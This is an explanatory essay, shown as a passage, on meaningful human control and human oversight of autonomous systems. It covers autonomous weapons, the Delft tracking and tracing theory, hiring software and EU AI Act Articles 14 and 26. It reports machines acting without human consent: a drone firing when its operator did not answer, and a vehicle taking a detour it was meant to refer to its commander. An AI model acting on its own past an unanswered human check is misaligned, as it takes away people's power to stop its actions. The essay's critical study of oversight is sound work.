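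His own story fits his conclusion poorly, because a well-informed human made the decision and got it wrong. It is better evidence about responsibility, because Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision had been his, whereas after the Reaper strike each person involved could say that someone else was responsible.

### Switching a weapon on, and commanding it

A contributor to the ICRC's law and policy blog, writing after a 2018 roundtable and not stating the organisation's position, went further than Trabucco and argued that an autonomous weapon is a means of human control rather than a replacement for it. People write the weapon's software and, even if it learns, define how it learns. An army deciding whether to use one is therefore choosing between a person's live decision and a decision process that people specified earlier. In the contributor's view, a commander who activates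 the weapon knowing that an attack may result has made a human decision to attack, though perhaps a broad one that resembles a policy.

This usefully corrects talk of machines "deciding" to kill, but it is too broad as an account of meaningful control. If human-written software is enough, every autonomous weapon that works properly is under human control, including the Reaper that fired without an answer. Article 36 warned against this sort of reassurance in 2013, when it observed that some human control will always exist.

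The ICRC contributor also gave a more demanding definition, which an army can fail to meet. Under it, meaningful human control means taking whatever human or technical measures are necessary to ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and all legal and ethical constraints. A reader of the blog objected that programmers cannot anticipate what a learning machine will learn. The contributor replied that developers would have to limit in advance what it could learn and verify those limits. But it was still unclear whether lawyers should review a weapon again whenever it learned something significant, or review the learning process once. The contributor thought that anyone persuaded by the argument from human dignity should demand a minimum of human involvement for its own sake and not call it control.

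In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". They start from mission command, a philosophy that many Western armies profess, in which a commander states a mission's purpose, desired outcome and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Under "meaningful human command", a machine would likewise act autonomously within the commander's intent, and the military unit as a whole would be accountable. Hepworth and colleagues argue that direct control depends on communication links that an enemy can disrupt, and that it wastes the speed for which armies want autonomy. They take the term from Devitt (2023), who proposed something closer to a patient's advance care directive, with instructions fixed beforehand for a range of situations.

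They illustrate the idea with an autonomous ground vehicle that has to take an unconscious soldier to surgery. It offers the commander three routes, and the commander chooses the partly covered one, telling the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

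Hepworth and colleagues regard this as disciplined initiative, which a commander hopes for in a good subordinate. In a medical evacuation it probably is, since the soldier could have died if the vehicle had waited by the tree. But the vehicle did much the same thing as the Reaper: when it was supposed to consult a human and got no answer, it carried on according to its own estimate of what the mission required. A concept of command for weapons would need a rule for when a human doesn't answer, and the evacuation story suggests the wrong one, because carrying on is the dangerous choice when the action is a strike.

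The comparison with human subordinates is also incomplete. Mission command rests on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can have confidence in a machine but that the machine cannot return it. A lieutenant can also be court-martialled for exceeding an order, and can refuse an unlawful order on grounds that nobody wrote down beforehand.

### When would control be missing?

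If earlier decisions can count as human control, a critic may fairly ask what a weapon without human control would look like. Answers vary, and by some, the Reaper strike would count as under human control.

| What counts as control | When it is missing | The Reaper strike |
|---|---|---|
| A human orders and judges each attack (Roff and Moyes) | Nobody ordered or judged this attack | Control was missing |
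| Officials have reviewed and approved the weapon (Directive 3000.09) | The weapon fails a required review, or troops use it outside its approval | Missing only if the approval did not cover firing without an answer |
| The machine acts within the commander's intent (Hepworth and colleagues) | It acts outside that intent | Depends on whether the commander wanted it to wait |
| Humans wrote the software and activated the weapon (the ICRC blog's broader argument) | The weapon malfunctions | Present, if the drone worked as its makers programmed it |

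Roff's 2024 essay contains a reply to the critic, which is that an autonomous weapon is impermissible if it does not comply with the established rules or with new ones that states may adopt. A flow chart in the Department of Defense's directive includes a similar condition. If the review does not end in approval, the instruction is "Do not develop or field the system." A procedure that can end in refusal is a limit. It has an advantage over a limit on attacks because it can stop a badly designed weapon before it kills anyone, whereas a commander cannot discover a software fault in fifteen seconds.

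The firmness of this limit depends on the standards and on who applies them. Under the directive, the department writes the standards, its own officials apply them, and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although Congress must now be told. Reviewers check that the design minimises failures, but the directive defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Lawfare explains that the policy neither prohibits nor allows any specific type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, complained in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* that the directive lays out a process but does not state the department's overall policy on autonomy.

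A weapon can also stay outside the review if it counts as semi-autonomous, an exemption that depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could already run fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. As of 2019, according to Breaking Defense, the department had not required any weapon to go through the senior review, so there was no example of a refusal. The prospect of a review may have discouraged risky projects, or the exemptions may have covered everything the military wanted at the time.

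Outside reviewers, published standards and a ban on waivers would make the procedure much stricter, but it would still limit weapons rather than attacks. Zamani, writing for the Lieber Institute, accepts this and argues that meaningful human control works better as a framework for designing and reviewing weapons than as a test on the battlefield. That may be the most armies can apply consistently. But once a weapon has passed review, a commander can use it for an attack that nobody has judged and still comply with the procedure.

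Roff's reply therefore restores a limit only where the rules contain one. The Senate committee's draft, for example, mostly concerns supervision, testing and record-keeping, but it also forbids, without exception, the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A similar clause could prohibit a drone from firing when its operator has not answered. Testers could check that the drone complied before it entered service, and investigators could check the records after a strike. That clause would have protected the six people in Trabucco's scenario, whereas passing a review would not have been enough.

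## Control as a property of any human-machine system

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a definition of meaningful human control that would apply to drones, cars and software that ranks job applicants. A clause that stops a drone from firing until a human responds doesn't help someone designing either of the other two. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* starts from the complaint that policymakers and engineers in the weapons debate liked the phrase but had no theory of what it meant, so they could not derive laws or design rules from it.

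Article 36's example of the person at the fire button had shown that being "in the loop" was too weak a test. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may have no time to think, or no idea what the machine can do. These people lack the kind of control that makes a person responsible for an action, which philosophers had already analysed in the debate on free will.

### Guidance control

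Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed a 1998 theory of responsibility from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. On this view, whether people remain responsible after delegating a decision to a machine depends on how they delegate it. If responsibility required an uncaused power that only humans have, delegation might remove responsibility automatically.

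According to Fischer and Ravizza, people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it, which requires the process that led to the action to meet two conditions.

- **Responsiveness to reasons.** The process must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against acting, and to make the person act on them, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble outside, knows he should help and cannot leave the house does not meet this condition.
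- **Ownership.** The process must be the person's own. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that other people may judge them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are someone else's.

Fischer and Ravizza wrote their conditions for a single human mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so they apply the conditions to the drone, its interface and its crew together. They adapt responsiveness to reasons as "tracking" and ownership as "tracing".

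### Tracking and tracing

Tracking requires a system to respond to "the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven drew on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make this requirement more exact. In Nozick's theory, a person who knows something would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. A sensor that checks a target for children must likewise report children if there are any and report none if there are none.

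These "would" conditions exclude machines that get the right answer by luck. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, apparently without error, by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

To be under human control, a system has to track human reasons as well as facts, so its behaviour would have to change if the relevant people's reasons changed. A drone that detected every child and fired anyway would track the facts but not the reasons.

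Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The tracing condition takes its name from another idea in the literature on responsibility. A drunk driver may be incapable of controlling the car at the moment of a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink. The condition combines this idea with the separate idea of ownership. Responsibility may lie with an earlier decision, provided that whoever made it was able to understand what they were setting in motion.

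To meet this condition, one person must understand both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No one meets the condition, even though no one has acted in bad faith. This creates a responsibility gap, in which no person can fairly be held responsible for harm the machine causes.

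Both conditions can be met when no one is operating the machine. Tracking depends on how the machine would behave in different circumstances, and engineers can largely settle that in advance. Tracing can lead back to a designer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagreed with critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, who insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Like Roff and Moyes with their three layers, they looked for control far from the battlefield, but they did not also require someone to judge every attack.

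They also disagreed with the military lawyer Mark Roorda, who thought NATO's existing targeting procedures could keep such weapons under control. A procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon, but it does not ensure that the commander can. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed six factors a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could deactivate it immediately.

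### Two crashes

In 2016 a man died when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove into a lorry crossing the road. The software had mistaken the lorry's white side for sky. Autopilot required him to watch the road and be ready to take over, but he did not brake.

The Tesla crash can be compared with an invented one, in which a driverless taxi comes over a hill in the rain and a lorry is blocking the road. The taxi brakes at once but slides into the lorry at low speed, and a passenger breaks an arm. The company's safety director had set the taxi's maximum speed for wet roads, knowing its stopping distance. The table shows how the two conditions apply to both crashes, on a plausible reading of the Tesla case.

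| What the conditions require | Tesla, 2016 | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks the relevant facts | No: it did not recognise the lorry | Yes: it recognised the lorry and the wet road |
| The system tracks the relevant human reasons | No: the driver wanted to arrive alive, but the car did not slow down when he stopped supervising it | Yes: it drives more slowly in rain, as passengers' safety and traffic law require |
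| Someone understands what the system can do | The company did; the driver probably overestimated it | The safety director did |
| That same person accepts responsibility for its effects | Doubtful: the company had left supervision to the driver | Yes: the director knew that injured passengers could blame her |

The taxi was under meaningful human control, even though nobody was driving it and it crashed. If the director set the speed too high, she is to blame for using her control badly, not for lacking it. The Tesla was not under meaningful human control, even though a man sat at the wheel, and it would have been just as far from such control if no lorry had crossed its path.

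The Tesla did respond to some of its driver's reasons, since it would have stopped if he had pressed the brake in time. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished "proximal" reasons, such as the intention to brake now, from "distal" ones, such as the plan to get home safely. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains that a car can respond perfectly to proximal reasons but not to distal ones. Better automation could therefore increase human control, for example by pulling the car over whenever its driver stopped paying attention.

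Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it had its own lane. To meet the tracing condition, they would also study what drivers are able and motivated to do, and change driver training and licensing to match.

### Four properties for developers

A developer cannot do much with an instruction to "track human reasons". A Delft group that included van den Hoven proposed four properties that are more practical in *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021). The group developed the list by brainstorming across several disciplines, so it is a reasoned proposal rather than an experimental finding.

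One of the two examples is hiring software that interviews applicants by video and scores their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. It was trained on interviews with current employees and on their performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody receives an explanation of them.

Car makers already specify an "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which their automation can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want developers to specify an explicit moral domain as well, which sets out where and how a system ought to work. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. Developers have to find out what matters to the people affected, for example through interviews and workshops. They then have to build in limits, much as flight software prevents a pilot from taking an aircraft outside its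 safe range. In hiring, an employer may want more applicants and less discrimination, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. This process may lead to a decision not to use AI for the task at all.

People and software need compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the software is steering while the software is set to leave the steering to the driver. In hiring, the difficulty is often the meaning of words such as "teamwork" and "creativity". Software trained on old performance reviews may measure something that neither the employer nor the applicant would call teamwork or creativity. The developer has to decide what each side needs to know about the other and provide that information through the interface or training.

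**Ability and authority.** Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from research on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to change, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs the software's list has authority without ability, as does a driver whose car alerts them only at the last second. The developer must check whether real users have enough time, information and skill to control the system, and if they do not, change the tools, the training or the division of work.

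The links between human decisions and machine actions run in two directions. Whoever makes a morally significant decision, such as where to set the pass mark, must be aware at that moment of being responsible for what follows. An investigator must also be able to find the human decisions behind any outcome, such as a rejection. Developers therefore have to record their design choices and why they made them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be more demanding than the original tracing condition, which required a suitable person to exist but didn't require anyone to document the connection.

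The interview software does badly on at least the last two properties. The employer has the authority to choose the pass mark but cannot tell what a score means, and an applicant who asks why she failed will not get an answer.

All four properties come in degrees, and improving any of them produces "more meaningful human control". A system that completely lacks one of them is not under meaningful human control, but a system that has all four may still fall short, and no level above zero is set as sufficient.

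### Whose reasons?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but deliberately leave open whose. This is sensible for cars, which should follow traffic law even when the driver is in a hurry, but it leads to an odd result for weapons. They conclude that a commander who gains an advantage by using a weapon she knows cannot comply with the law of war still has meaningful human control over it, because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she understands what she is doing. The attack is unlawful, but there is no responsibility gap because she is plainly guilty. They accept this result, since they never claimed that control was enough to make conduct right.

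Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks the tracking condition is ambiguous because the reasons it refers to could be motivating or normative. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory of guidance control must be about normative reasons. Drug addicts act on their motivating reasons all the time, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop.

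He is probably right about the theory, and the correction would change the verdict on the commander. The presence of civilians is a reason not to fire, whatever the commander wants, so a weapon that cannot respond to their presence does not track the relevant reasons.

The correction creates another problem. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If braking would save a life, that is a reason for the manufacturer as much as for the driver. The fact that a car tracks this reason therefore does not show which of them controls it, although some of the account's supporters had used tracking to help identify who is responsible.

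Veluwenkamp gives defenders of the account three options. They could reject those moral theories, settle for motivating reasons and give up the support of the free-will literature, or let tracing alone determine who is responsible. He prefers the third. It requires the smallest concession, but it leaves tracking as a test of whether the machine behaves well, which makes it less clear why passing that test should count as human control.

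For AI agents, which carry out long series of actions by themselves, Baum and colleagues suggest a more practical answer, which is to have someone write the reasons down. Their example is the head of a research group whose software agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would save no time if she had to approve every reply, but she could miss a breach of confidence if she only reviewed overall patterns from time to time. So she sets a "normative agenda" in advance, made up of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must refer a matter to her. Afterwards she inspects the agent's records and revises the agenda. She must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. This settles whose reasons count by giving one person the job of stating them. The students and journalists who write to her have no part in stating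 them, though the confidences at risk may be theirs.

### How much is enough?

Fischer and Ravizza required only "moderate" responsiveness to reasons, and the Delft account inherits this vagueness. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. A care robot, for instance, should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise leave how much responsiveness is enough to a detailed study of each context. No single threshold could suit both cars and hiring, but neither paper specifies who should set the threshold, and a company that sets its own has an interest in a low one.

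Researchers have begun to measure control. *CARE-Drive* (2026) is a framework for testing whether the decisions of AI driving models change systematically in response to explicit human reasons. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports a simulator study in which people overtook on a two-lane road while the car managed its speed and part of the steering. The study compared objective measurements with the drivers' own sense of control. Such work can show engineers that one design gives more control than another, but a regulator would still have to decide how much control is enough. A driver's sense of control is also uncertain evidence, because someone who overestimates a car's abilities may feel entirely in control of it.

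### One phrase, many demands

The philosopher Scott Robbins objects that people use "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recounts his word-by-word analysis of the phrase. The "human" could be the designer, the operator, the person affected by the system, or a government. What they control could be the training data, the inputs, the outputs, or the decision whether to use AI for a task at all. A developer can provide one of these kinds of control while neglecting the others. Robbins, a cyclist, gives the example of making eye contact with drivers to make sure they have seen him. He cannot do this with a driverless car, so he loses some control over his own safety.

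Defenders of the Delft account can reply that it already covers much of this. It extends to roads, training and institutions, and the moral domain described by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues includes what applicants want. This reply works for designers, operators and governments, but not for the cyclist. A car could track his interest in staying alive, and an engineer could accept full responsibility for the car, while he had no control over it. The two conditions protect people like him only by requiring others to take account of them.

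### From banning attacks to closing gaps

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war, and that armies should therefore not use autonomous weapons that leave nobody responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that designers, trainers and lawmakers can close this responsibility gap. Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Veluwenkamp answers that even if they are right, designers would still need to make sure the right person has control.

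Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with campaigners that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if people let them start attacks unsupervised in unpredictable surroundings. But they left open the possibility that, after technical and institutional progress, a highly autonomous weapon could be under such control on the right kind of mission. Unlike Article 36's rule on individual attacks, the Delft definition neither rules out any type of machine nor makes a lack of control unlawful. Lawmakers could add that prohibition, but they would have to decide how much control to require.

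The concept's origin in the weapons debate has also become less visible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues still traced the term to that debate. Liu and Xu write in the introduction to their December 2025 chapter that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven introduced the concept, and a few pages later that Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. Engineers who know the concept from work on cars or hiring have usually met it as the conditions of tracking and tracing, neither of which refers to attacks.

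## Human oversight as a legal duty to reduce risk

The Delft philosophers left lawmakers to decide how much control to require and what should happen without it. The EU partly answered these questions in Article 14 of the AI Act, which uses the term "human oversight". Providers may sell a high-risk system only if people can effectively oversee it, and the amount of oversight required depends on the risk. Software that ranks job applicants is again a good test case because it can process far more people than a recruiter could interview.

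### The five paragraphs of Article 14

The first paragraph requires a provider to design the system, including its screens and other interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it for as long as it is in use. The official text on the European Commission's website does not define "effectively". The paragraph requires only that effective oversight be possible, so hiring software can comply even if the employer who buys it never checks a ranking, in which case the failure would be the employer's.

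Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This covers both the use the provider intended and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning departures from that use that ordinary human behaviour could be expected to produce. Suppose the manual for the hiring software describes its rankings as suggestions. If busy recruiters will predictably treat them as decisions, that is arguably a foreseeable misuse, and the provider has to design for it instead of relying on the manual.

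The third paragraph requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the risk. The provider must identify these measures before sale, but it may build them into the product, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do some of each. The hiring software could show which parts of a CV raised or lowered a score. The provider could also instruct the employer to have someone read a sample of the lowest-ranked applications.

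The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies (a recruiter might need to know that the software reads foreign diplomas badly);
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability or a place in the queue;
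- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar so that it halts in a safe state.

The last item suits machinery better than hiring. A factory press is safe once it stops, but if a recruiter stops the ranking the day before interviews, the employer may still invite whoever the software has already ranked. The item on automation bias requires only awareness, and a recruiter can be well aware of the tendency and still give in to it.

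The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people, typically at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule is the part of Article 14 closest to what the NGO Article 36 wanted for attacks, because it applies to each identification and forbids any action if the check is missing. However, the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems, so the exception could cover more cases than the rule.

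### What the employer must do

Article 14 mostly addresses providers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Together the two articles come close to the Delft group's ordering of ability, authority and responsibility. The provider has to make the software understandable enough for a recruiter to question it, and the employer has to give the recruiter the authority to do so.

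Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources. In the hiring case, the employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the software and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it is using the software. If it has reason to think the software presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Under the Act, these include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a ranking that illegally discriminated against women could count as one.

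The standard for overseers is higher than for other staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the general duty of AI literacy. Organisations now have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An employer that gave its overseers the same half-hour introduction as everyone else might comply with that duty and still break Article 26.

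Practice may lag behind the legal duty. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticises companies for pointing to an organisational chart and assuming that it proves oversight. A chart can show who has authority over the software, but not whether that person understands its scores or has time to look at them.

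### Oversight and acceptable risk

Oversight is one part of a larger process, which the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are, take measures against them, and repeat these steps throughout the system's life. For example, hiring software might give low scores to people with gaps in their employment, which would put mothers at a disadvantage.

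1. The provider first has to eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as this is technically feasible. It could retrain the software without the dates of employment.
2. For what it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate. The software could send a recruiter every application whose score fell sharply because of a gap.
3. It gives the employer information and, where appropriate, training, taking into account what it can expect the employer's staff to know already.

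The measures must leave only risk that "is judged to be acceptable". The article does not specify who decides this, but in practice the provider judges first and a national authority may disagree later. The process also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. For example, if an employer gives its recruiters ten seconds to review each application, the provider can warn against this but can hardly prevent it.

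The Act requires a provider to first reduce the bias in its product if it can. Human oversight belongs mainly to the second step, so a provider cannot easily justify a badly biased product by saying that the recruiter will correct it.

### What makes oversight effective?

Article 14 leaves "effectively" undefined, and Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition. They reason that people want oversight because it is useful, so it is effective insofar as it achieves its objective, and they take the main objective to be reducing risk. A person can reliably do that if four conditions hold:

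- **Causal power.** Some action open to the overseer would avert the risk. Someone with a broken stop button lacks this power, as does someone whose objections the organisation routinely ignores.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the risk, and about which action would help.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose that action and carry it out. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind wanders, this condition fails.
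- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three are enough to make a person morally responsible. They sum up their view as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions".

The fourth condition, which concerns intentions, separates this definition from the Delft account. In the Delft account, a commander who knowingly used an unlawful weapon had meaningful human control because the weapon responded to her reasons. Sterz and colleagues would consider her responsible but ineffective as an overseer. Articles 14 and 26 cover an overseer's power and knowledge, and touch on self-control by mentioning automation bias, but do not address intentions. An employer could therefore appoint a competent, well-trained recruiter who shares the software's prejudice against older applicants.

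Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms when they describe human oversight. "Meaningful", the campaigners' word, here refers to how well a person reduces risk.

Lawmakers could have chosen a purpose for human oversight other than reducing risk. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) observe in *Better together?* that scholars often justify oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy, in the sense of self-determination. The EU's non-binding ethics guidelines of 2019 also linked oversight to autonomy. The AI Act does not name autonomy as the purpose of oversight, and Article 14 refers only to health, safety and fundamental rights.

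Article 14 only requires oversight to be in proportion to the risk, so a provider can, up to a point, justify less human involvement by showing that its software makes fewer mistakes than people do. It could not use that argument if the purpose of oversight were autonomy.

Sterz and colleagues describe a design that suggests reducing risk can conflict with aims such as autonomy, although they see no inherent conflict at first sight. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. A person picks from the set unless it has only one answer, in which case the software decides alone. For certain tasks, this restriction made the joint decisions more accurate. Judged by risk, limiting the person's options was an improvement, but someone who cares about autonomy would count it as a loss. Article 14 would still require that the overseer be able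 to reject the whole set, but its stated aim of reducing risk gives providers a reason to make such rejections rare.

Corrêa and colleagues also connect oversight to fairness, because people may correct a system's bias, can be accountable when software cannot, and can bring empathy to a decision. For example, a teacher might talk to a failing student, learn that the student has to care for siblings at home, and extend a deadline. They conclude that the Act only partly supports these aims, noting among other things that it has no provisions on how long oversight should last. The abilities in Article 14 all concern the system and its output, so a recruiter can have every one of them without ever speaking to an applicant.

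### What a provider must do before selling

A high-risk system that fails Article 14 may not lawfully go on the EU market, because Article 16 requires the provider to make sure that the system meets the Act's main requirements, including human oversight. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before sale, according to the text of Article 16 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems and other parties*. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 46*, part of the Act's preamble, organisations should also put high-risk systems into service or use them only if they comply.

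A conformity assessment demonstrates that a system meets the requirements. Hiring software goes through "internal control", which involves no outside inspector under the European Commission's *Article 43*. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system.

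Of the systems the Act lists by area of use, only biometric ones can require an outside assessor. The Digital Omnibus amended the assessment rules but kept this division. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other areas, but it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

Under the Act, a provider that substantially modifies its system must have it assessed again. A system that continues to learn after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first one. The contributor to the ICRC's blog left the problem of continued learning unresolved for weapons.

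Technical standards are meant to make the oversight duty more concrete. Providers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply, but only once the EU has published those standards in its Official Journal, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. In 2025, the international standards organisation ISO was also working on ISO/IEC 42105, which Corrêa and colleagues describe as guidelines on human oversight for organisations of every type, covering the whole life cycle of an AI system. International guidelines do not create the presumption of compliance by themselves. A provider could cite them as evidence of good practice, but an authority could still find its oversight measures inadequate.

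artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* sets fines for providers that breach Article 16 and deployers that breach Article 26 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A software firm with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore pay up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million no more than €120,000. In setting the amount, authorities consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, how many people it affected, how much damage they suffered, and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. The fines fall on the organisation, not on the recruiter it appointed as overseer. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

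### When and where the duty applies

The human oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because standards were late and partly because member states had been slow to set up the enforcement authorities. The new dates depend on the type of system and on when its provider first put it on the market.

| System | When the duty applies |
|---|---|
| Hiring software first sold on or after 2 December 2027 | From the first sale |
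| Hiring software first sold before that date | Only after a significant change in its design |
| The same older software, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028, for newly launched or significantly changed models |

The second row shows a considerable gap. According to the preamble to the European Union's Omnibus, the exemption covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copies already sold. A provider that sells the first copy of a system in November 2027 may keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 14 as long as the design stays the same. Software companies update their products often, so many will eventually lose the exemption, but the prospect of losing it gives them a reason to avoid calling an update significant.

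The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and requires the Commission to add equivalent rules to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

The Act's exclusion for purely military systems also covers defence and national security. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, whatever kind of organisation sells or uses it. A private contractor operating a loitering munition for a defence ministry therefore has no duty under Article 14. An arms manufacturer does have a duty if it uses AI to rank applicants for its accounts department. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and to an airport, the Act can apply only to the airport's use.

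### The case for a duty to reduce risk

Supporters can argue first that authorities can enforce the duty. Specific organisations are responsible for it and must keep documents, and an authority can demand proof and impose fines. Under Article 36's proposed rule, an investigator would have to find out what a commander knew and considered before a strike, often in a war zone and with the commander's own army holding the records. An investigator of hiring software can ask for the technical documentation, instructions and logs. The argument is weaker while providers assess themselves, because an authority may not look at a product until someone complains.

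The duty also takes effect before anyone suffers harm. Trabucco's drone operator had fifteen seconds to override a system designed to fire if it received no answer. Article 14 is meant to catch such a design during development, when it is easy to change. This matters in hiring because an applicant who receives a standard rejection has little reason to suspect that the software misread her diploma. A remedy that depended on her complaint would often come too late or not at all.

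The most persuasive argument for supervising the system as a whole is that it can reveal an injustice that no individual decision reveals. Suppose an employer receives 40,000 applications a year. Reading them all at five minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours, or roughly two people working full-time. The employer could afford that, but a recruiter who reads one application at a time sees one plausible rejection after another. Only someone who looks at thousands of rankings together will notice that women with career breaks do worse than men with the same qualifications. A rule that required human judgement in every case would not necessarily bring this pattern to light.

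The same argument can also count against human oversight. Corrêa and colleagues note that automated oversight is preferable where the amount of information and the accuracy required far exceed human ability, as in monitoring electricity distribution. Software would also be better than a recruiter at finding patterns in 40,000 rankings. Article 14 requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee the system, but they may use monitoring tools. A sensible employer would therefore have software look for the patterns and people decide which ones are unfair.

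### Testing one hiring system

The case for the duty depends on an authority being able to tell whether oversight works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to check. An auditor can use a checklist derived from Article 14, which includes whether overseers are adequately trained and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can observe overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the system correctly.

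The two methods could produce opposite results for the same hiring software. Suppose four recruiters review 200 ranked applications between them. Researchers have planted serious mistakes in 20 of the rankings, such as placing a qualified nurse last because the software misread a date. The figures below are invented.

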